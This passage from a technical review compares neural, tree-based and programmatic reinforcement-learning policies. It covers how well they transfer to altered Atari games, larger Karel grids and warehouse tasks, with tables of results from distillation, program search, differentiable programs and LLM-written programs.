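| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 → 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 → 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
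| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |

The third column shows that the same kind of network can play the altered versions of the first five games well. The networks are therefore expressive enough, and they fail because of what they learned from the original games.

In Kangaroo, the player can walk safely to the end of the level when there are no enemies, but a network trained on that version also scored 0, the same as random play. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the networks had never received a reward for reaching the end. The networks therefore failed because they had never learned this skill, not because they relied on a misleading cue.

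HackAtari's score table has no symbolic agents, so it doesn't show whether they would do better. A larger study, published a year later by several of the same researchers, includes some symbolic agents.

### Are object-based agents more robust?

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on 17 games with about 30 alterations, most of which make the game easier. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. They fall into groups that differ in their inputs and in the form of the policy:

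| Agents | Input | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO, IMPALA | Screen images | Neural network |
| OCCAM | Images with the background masked | Neural network |
| Object-centric networks | Objects on the screen | Neural network |
| SCoBots | Objects, and concepts such as the distance between two of them | Decision tree |

Every type of agent lost a good part of its score on the altered games. SCoBots lost the least, about 20% overall after adjusting for random play. IMPALA, which sees only images but has a more complex neural network than the others, lost a larger share but still averaged above the expert human level on the altered games. An engineer who wants predictable behaviour might prefer SCoBots, while one who needs the most points might still choose IMPALA.

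The study includes networks with object inputs, so it offers some evidence on whether the advantage of SCoBots comes from those inputs or from their symbolic form. SCoBots lost less performance than those networks, so object inputs don't explain the whole advantage. But SCoBots also use concepts that people designed, and these may contribute as much as the tree. Giving the same concepts to a network would separate their effect from the tree's.

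The benefit of object inputs also depends on the alteration. If an agent reads object positions directly from the console's memory, which HackAtari makes possible, painting the cars black doesn't change its input. Object inputs don't protect an agent against the lazy enemy in Pong, because the opponent's paddle is one of the objects. According to Blüml and colleagues, the 2024 study that introduced SCoBots found that both neural and symbolic agents relied on that paddle.

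The Pong case is another example of how a readable policy can help designers find and correct mistakes. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's decision, mark the ball and both paddles. This suggests that the network plays sensibly but doesn't show how it uses each object. In a tree, a designer can see a test on the opponent's position, remove that input and retrain. Marton and colleagues cite the SCoBots study as showing that interpretable trees can help correct such mistakes.

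Kohler and colleagues' 2024 method, INTERPRETER, distills neural networks into tree-shaped programs that a user can edit. Blüml and colleagues did not include it among their agents, so their results don't show how its programs would perform in altered games.

Blüml and colleagues also recruited 128 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played an altered version for 15. They conclude that people adapt far better than any of the agents, including the symbolic ones. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they always played the altered game last, after nearly half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played it, while the agents' policies were fixed.

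### Logic rules from a small warehouse

Symbolic rules can also describe a network that someone else trained. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, trained two neural agents to fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse. Each agent sees a 7×7 block of cells around itself. The researchers recorded what the agents did and used a program called ILASP to find the shortest set of logic rules that fits the recordings. Two of the resulting rules, in plain words, are:

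```
move forward  if  you carry nothing
              and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north

turn right    if  you carry a requested shelf
              and a delivery point is at least one cell to the east
```

They extracted the rules in a warehouse of 11×10 cells with 32 shelves, two of them requested at any time. They then compared the rules with the behaviour of agents in harder settings, including a warehouse of 20×10 cells with 80 shelves. The measure is the activation rate. For an action $a$,

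$$\text{activation rate}(a) = \frac{\text{times the agent chose } a \text{ and the rules also gave } a}{\text{times the agent chose } a}.$$

In the small warehouse, the rate for the complete set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. In the other settings it fell for every action, most in the larger warehouses. The rules for picking up and putting down a shelf transferred best. Veronese and colleagues explain that loading has one clear purpose, whereas an agent can replace a right turn with three left turns. They suggest loading rules as candidates for reuse in new environments.

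This experiment provides little evidence about whether symbolic policies transfer, because the networks control the agents throughout and the rules only describe them. It doesn't test how many shelves the agents would deliver if they followed the rules. A high activation rate doesn't guarantee good rules either, since rules that allowed every action in every situation would have a rate of 100% and be useless for control. The rate is below 30% even in the original warehouse, so the rules miss most of what the agents do, and reading them is a poor way to predict the agents' behaviour anywhere.

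Individual rules can still point to possible problems. Under one rule, an agent with a requested shelf moves forward if another agent is anywhere in view to the east. Delivering shelves doesn't seem to require this, and the rule may only reflect how the two agents shared a small warehouse. One could test whether it helps or harms by running the rules as a policy in both warehouses and counting deliveries with and without it.

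## Whether learning can find a program that transfers

LEAPS never found a program that solves Karel's Harvester task, although Trivedi and colleagues could write one by hand. To make such programs easier to find, researchers have tried copying a trained network, searching by trial and error, making programs differentiable so they can be trained with gradients, and asking a language model to write them. Many of these studies score programs only on the tasks used to find them, so there is less evidence on transfer than on training scores.

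### Copying a network

Distillation replaces a delayed reward with a recommended action for every state, which makes learning easier. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues used to extract their trees, works like this:

1. Train a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return that follows action $a$ in state $s$.
2. Let the network play, and record the states it reaches and the actions it chooses.
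3. Fit a tree to a sample of these records. States where a mistake would be costly appear more often, in proportion to $\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$.
4. Let the tree play and, as in NDPS, add the network's answers for the states it reaches.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the tree with the highest return.

The student usually scores lower than its teacher. If $f$ is the network, $\hat\pi$ the student and $\Pi$ the student's class of policies, the loss has two parts:

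$$R(f) - R(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{R(f) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} R(\pi)}_{\text{representation gap}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} R(\pi) - R(\hat\pi)}_{\text{search gap}}.$$

The representation gap is the loss that remains even with the best policy in the class. The search gap is the additional loss from failing to find that policy.

When a student scores low, finding a better program of similar size helps show which gap caused it. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) ran VIPER with trees up to six levels deep. On DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent fetches a key to open a door, the network scored 0.97 and the tree 0.55. On the lunar lander task, the network scored 283 and the tree 164. Their own method, which learns if-else programs of the same maximum depth without a teacher, scored 0.95 on DoorKey and 260 on lunar lander. Short programs can therefore come close to the network on both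 tasks, which suggests that much of VIPER's loss was a search gap. However, a standard tree may also have a larger representation gap, because it tests one input at a time, while each condition in the if-else programs weighs all the inputs together.

A policy copied from a network can also outscore that network. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to random goals, the network scored 174 and the tree copied from it scored 329. All these figures are averages over three seeds, measured on the training tasks.

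In the training environments, student programs tend to inherit the failures of their teacher networks, as the crashes of the NDPS racing programs showed. But on the new tracks in the 2018 study, the programs finished where their teachers crashed. The programs had never been trained on the networks' outputs for those tracks, so they had no failures to copy, and a controller with two sensors could not have reproduced most of the networks' behaviour anyway.

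Distilled trees have transferred less well. Trivedi and colleagues used VIPER to distill the decision trees in their Karel comparison, and those trees lost most of their return on the larger mazes.

Varied environments help a policy that learns from reward, but they help an imitator only where its teacher still acts correctly. If the teacher is unreliable in the new environments, adding them to the distillation data can even do harm. For example, in a corridor of 30 cells, the small network that mixed the cell number with the view ahead outputs "move" in the first 8 cells and "turn" in the next 21, although the way is clear in all 29. A student whose only input is whether the way is clear would learn the more common action and turn in the first cell. The same student would have learned the perfect rule from the seven-cell corridor alone.

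### Searching the language directly

LEAPS doesn't need a teacher, but it first has to learn a latent space of programs to search in. Carvalho and colleagues asked whether this space makes the search any easier, and compared it with plain hill climbing over the programs themselves:

1. Draw a random program from the language, using the same probabilities and size limits as LEAPS.
2. Make 250 variants. For each one, cut out a randomly chosen part of the program and grow a random replacement.
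3. Run every variant from 16 starting states and average the returns.
4. If the best variant beats the current program, continue from it. Otherwise start again from a new random program, until the search has evaluated a million programs.

Hill climbing reached the maximum return on all six original Karel tasks, including Harvester. The gap was clearer on four harder tasks. For these, the latent column shows results for LEAPS as first published.

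| Task (8×8 grid) | LEAPS | Hill climbing over programs |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke (visit every cell once) | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Seeder (put a marker in every cell) | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Snake (collect markers while the body grows) | 0.23 | 0.65 |

DoorKey gives a reward of 0.5 for picking up the key and 0.5 for reaching the goal, so LEAPS learned to pick up the key and got no further. To check whether its latent space contained a better program, Carvalho and colleagues took a good program from the other search, encoded it as a vector and searched nearby. They found a program that scored 0.72. None of 10,000 hill climbs from random points in the latent space had reached a program that good. This is clear evidence of a discoverability problem, because the latent space contains a good policy that the search failed to find.

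They didn't run the programs they found on larger grids, but they published several, and reading one is enough to predict a failure. A beam search in the latent space found this program for Harvester:

```
while the cell to the left is clear:
    move; pick; move; turn left
    pick; move; pick; move; turn left
    move; pick; move; turn left
    move; pick; move
```

The program collects every marker on the 8×8 grid. Away from the walls, each pass through the loop takes the robot around a small square and back to the cell where it began. The robot reaches new ground only when a wall blocks one of its moves. Since one pass contains eight moves, it never gets more than about a dozen cells from a wall, so on a 100×100 grid it would leave over half the markers behind. A fixed count is the usual warning sign of poor transfer, but this program has none, and its training score is perfect. A better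 search finds such programs faster, but it has no basis for rejecting them unless the training grids vary in size.

The hill-climbing solution for Harvester also looks doubtful. It repeats "move, pick" 14 times, which is more than enough to cross a row with six open cells but covers only a seventh of a row with 98.

### Making programs soft enough to train

*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* avoids both the teacher and the blind search by turning the program into something that gradients can improve. An if-statement normally runs one branch or the other. Qiu and Zhu blend the two branches $C$ and $E$ according to the value $b$ of the condition, using the same smooth function $\sigma$ as SYMPOL:

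$$\text{soft if}(b, C, E) = \sigma(b)\,C + (1-\sigma(b))\,E.$$

They soften the structure as well. Wherever the grammar allows a choice, such as ending the program with an action or adding another if-statement, the policy keeps both options and gives each a weight. Training then goes through four steps:

1. Improve the numbers inside the conditions and actions by reinforcement learning, with the structure weights fixed.
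2. Improve the structure weights, with the numbers fixed.
3. Alternate until the reward stops rising, then keep only the option with the largest weight at each choice.
4. Train the numbers in the remaining program again.

Step 3 can seriously harm performance. If a condition has the value 0.2 and its branches steer by +1 and −1, the soft program steers by 0.10, while a program with an ordinary if-statement steers by +1. Hu, Zhang and Baier measured the loss in performance and proposed DiPRL to remedy it. DiPRL adds a penalty on the entropy of the program's structure, $H = -\sum_d p_d \log p_d$, where $p_d$ is the probability that the program ends at depth $d$. The entropy is zero when only one structure is left. The penalty starts negligible and grows automatically while the entropy is above a target, so the search can cover different structures early on and settle on one before training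 ends.

| Average return in training | Soft program | Made discrete | After more training | DiPRL, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Two-legged runner with hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Pushing an object | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

The penalty limits how much the return can change when only the most likely structure is kept. Dropping the others discards a share $m$ of the probability, and $m \le 1 - e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy. If the values of the discarded and retained parts never differ by more than $\Delta$, the return changes by at most $\Delta m/(1-\gamma)$. With six equally likely depths, $m$ is 83%. DiPRL's target entropy is a tenth of the maximum, which limits $m$ to 16%.

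But the bound covers only discarded structure, and returns can fall for other reasons. On the hurdle task, the older method had already settled on one structure, with less than 1% of the probability left to discard, yet its return still fell from 250 to −849. Hu, Zhang and Baier attribute that fall to the hard thresholds that replaced the blended conditions. In the maze, the older method's soft program also remained better than any discrete one, so using a readable program meant losing about 140 points.

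This matters for transfer because the soft and discrete programs are different policies, so we would learn little about the version a person can read by testing the soft one in new environments. Hu, Zhang and Baier report no tests of either version in new environments. They warn that a short program can fail outside its training distribution and that people may trust it too much because they can read it. Both methods also use a grammar that has only if-else statements, so they can't represent a solution that needs an internal loop or a list.

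### Soft programs trained on many tasks

In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policy for Generalization within Task Domain* (2024), Wu, Shen and colleagues took up Qiu and Zhu's programs and did test them on unseen tasks. Their experiment is useful because it varies the form of the policy and the variety of its training separately. They trained some policies on one task with three objects, and others on tasks with one to four objects (five for Hiking). For the second group they used Reptile, a meta-learning method that trains briefly on one task after another and moves the shared parameters towards each result.

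The table shows the average number of steps needed on the largest unseen tasks. Lower is better, and 500 is the limit.

| Unseen task | Network, one task | Program, one task | Network, many tasks | Program, many tasks | Program with recurrent conditions, many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 7 discs | 386 | 500 | 250 | 258 | 151 |
| Hiking, 10 stars to collect | 374 | 386 | 325 | 182 | 68 |
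| Stacking, 8 plates | 267 | 342 | 235 | 73 | 61 |
| Robot arm: reach, 8 targets | 384 | 441 | 373 | 347 | 125 |
| Robot arm: push, 8 blocks | 378 | 376 | 410 | 68 | 63 |
| Robot arm: slide, 8 cylinders | 257 | 311 | 296 | 266 | 197 |
| Robot arm: stack, 8 blocks | 353 | 340 | 185 | 280 | 133 |

After training on one task, the programs needed more steps than the networks on five of the seven tasks and about as many on the other two. With varied training, the programs improved on all seven tasks and the networks on only five. The programs then did far better than the networks at hiking, stacking plates and pushing blocks, but clearly worse at stacking blocks. The differences on the other three tasks were small compared with the spread between runs. So the restricted form helped here, but only once training included enough tasks to show what they had in common.

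It is less clear how much these results support interpretable policies. Wu and colleagues describe the conditions as staying soft, which makes the program a weighted mixture of linear controllers, and a small neural network could have the same architecture. The strongest version also has recurrent networks inside its conditions. It receives past actions and rewards and keeps its memory between episodes of the same task, which goes beyond Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot transfer. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary recurrent network trained the same way, so memory alone could explain the gain in the last column.

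The Tower of Hanoi results are also a reason for caution. The best policy solved seven discs in 151 moves, close to the minimum of 127, which Wu and colleagues present as a success. But the same policy took 51 moves to solve three discs, which need only 7. A policy that had learned the general procedure would not take 44 extra moves with three discs and only 24 with seven.

### Rules from small tasks as advice

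Symbolic knowledge can also transfer by guiding a neural policy's training rather than controlling the agent itself. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) takes logic rules that earlier researchers had learned in small grids and uses them to guide a deep Q-network while it trains in larger ones. One rule for DoorKey recommends picking up a key if it has the same colour as the door and the agent carries nothing.

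The rules affect both how the network explores and how it chooses actions from its own estimates. When exploring, the network would normally choose among the five actions at random, with a 20% chance for each. With the confidence in the rules set at 0.8, if the rules recommend only one action, that action gets a 50% chance. When the network uses its own estimates, the method multiplies the value of each action $a$ by $1 + \varepsilon w_a$, where $w_a$ is 0.8 for recommended actions and 0.2 for the rest. The exploration rate $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.3 during training, which weakens the rules' influence, but even at the end the network chooses a recommended action unless another action's estimated value is about 17% higher.

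In an 8×8 grid with several keys of different colours, the guided network earned more than twice the return of an unguided one. On 16×16 grids, it was the only method to earn an acceptable return with one or two keys, and every method did badly with four. Setting the confidence close to 1 hurt performance. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to the limited accuracy of rules learned from simplified tasks.

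The network trains in the larger grids, so this is faster learning, not zero-shot transfer. Success in the small grid also can't explain why the rule includes the colour condition, which matters when there are four keys. The small grid had one door and one key that fitted it, so "pick up the key" would have worked just as well there. The condition probably reflects the predicates and constraints that people gave the rule learner.

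### Programs written by language models

Language models bring in outside knowledge on a much larger scale. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, use one to give hill climbing a better start:

1. Describe Karel's world and the task to GPT-4 in English, including the layout and size of the map.
2. Have the model write programs in a restricted form of Python, and convert these into Karel's language. Asking for Karel code directly worked less well. For StairClimber, only 45% of such programs were valid, against 89% with the detour.
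3. Run the programs from 32 starting states and rank them by return.
4. Improve the best ones by hill climbing, with 32 variants per step at first and up to 2,048 later.

Before any search, GPT-4's best programs for Harvester averaged 0.95, while LEAPS scored 0.45 after its whole search. On DoorKey, GPT-4's best programs averaged 0.63 and already had the right two-stage structure. Hill climbing then solved DoorKey after about 500,000 program evaluations, while earlier methods had not solved it reliably after a million. The search was necessary because when the researchers had GPT-4 revise its own programs, they stopped improving after about two rounds.

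Other researchers drop the special language and have the model revise the programs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, keep a pool of 16 Python controllers. At each step, GPT-4o-mini receives a few of them with their scores and images of their behavior, then writes a new controller to fix a visible fault or try a different strategy. On a lunar lander and a car-racing game, they report results comparable to PPO with the same number of environment resets. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) compares three ways of prompting a model to evolve lunar lander code, one of which includes hints about the task and statistics on how earlier attempts failed.

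None of these results establishes transfer to harder environments. Liu and colleagues score their programs on the same 32 starting states that guide the search. Their prompt also gives the size of the map, so a model could write a loop that runs exactly the right number of times for an 8×8 grid. The racing game generates new tracks, but from the same range, so it tests interpolation at most. The only clear success on a much larger environment is still the breadth-first search that a language model wrote for SparseMaze.

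As that example showed, a language model may supply a solution it picked up in training, so the transfer of its programs is weak evidence about the effect of program form. Liu and colleagues address the concern that the model memorised answers by checking what was public when GPT-4 was trained and by inventing two new Karel tasks, on which their method again beat plain hill climbing. But a model can produce a loop that walks a robot to a wall without having been trained on that task. People have written that loop in many languages for many purposes, and most of them wanted code that works for any size of input. A program from such a model may transfer because the model's training data covered, in effect, thousands of environments.

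The program form still helps, since a language model can write `while front_is_clear(): move()` but can't write out useful weights for a network. Two experiments could separate the effect of the form from the effect of the language model's knowledge. One would compare the language model's programs with programs from random search that have the same length and training score. If the language model's programs did better on 100×100 grids, its knowledge would be responsible, because the form is the same. The other would train a small network to imitate the language model's program on small grids, then test both on large ones. If the network did as well as the program, the knowledge would have carried over to a policy that isn't written as a program.

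### What people still have to design

Every route depends on choices that people make before learning starts.

| Route | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Distillation | The student's inputs and maximum size, a trained teacher, and for NDPS a sketch of the program |
| Search over programs | A grammar, the tests a program can run, the probability of each construct, and size limits |
| Soft programs | A grammar in which every construct has a gradient, and for some tasks ready-made skills |
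| Rules as advice | The predicates, and a translation between them and the network's states and actions |
| Language models | A description of the task and functions for reading the state; for Karel, also the language and a converter |

The ready-made skills can contribute a lot. For the four-legged robot in the maze, Qiu and Zhu first trained four neural policies, one each for walking up, down, left and right. The program has three branches that mix these skills, one of them 95% "up" and 5% "left". A person can read the route from the program, but the neural networks still control the walking. For longer mazes, Qiu and Zhu assume that an expert also supplies a simplified map.

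Language models reduce the work of adapting to new tasks but don't eliminate it. To add a new Karel task, Liu and colleagues only had to write a new description in English. To move to Minigrid, another family of grid tasks, they had to adapt the whole prompt and use a language whose tests take objects as inputs. Hu, Tong and colleagues need no special language. They left genetic programming out of their comparison because adapting a hand-made language to their two tasks would have taken too much effort.

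Neither study's measure of efficiency includes this effort, since Liu and colleagues count program evaluations and Hu, Tong and colleagues count environment resets.
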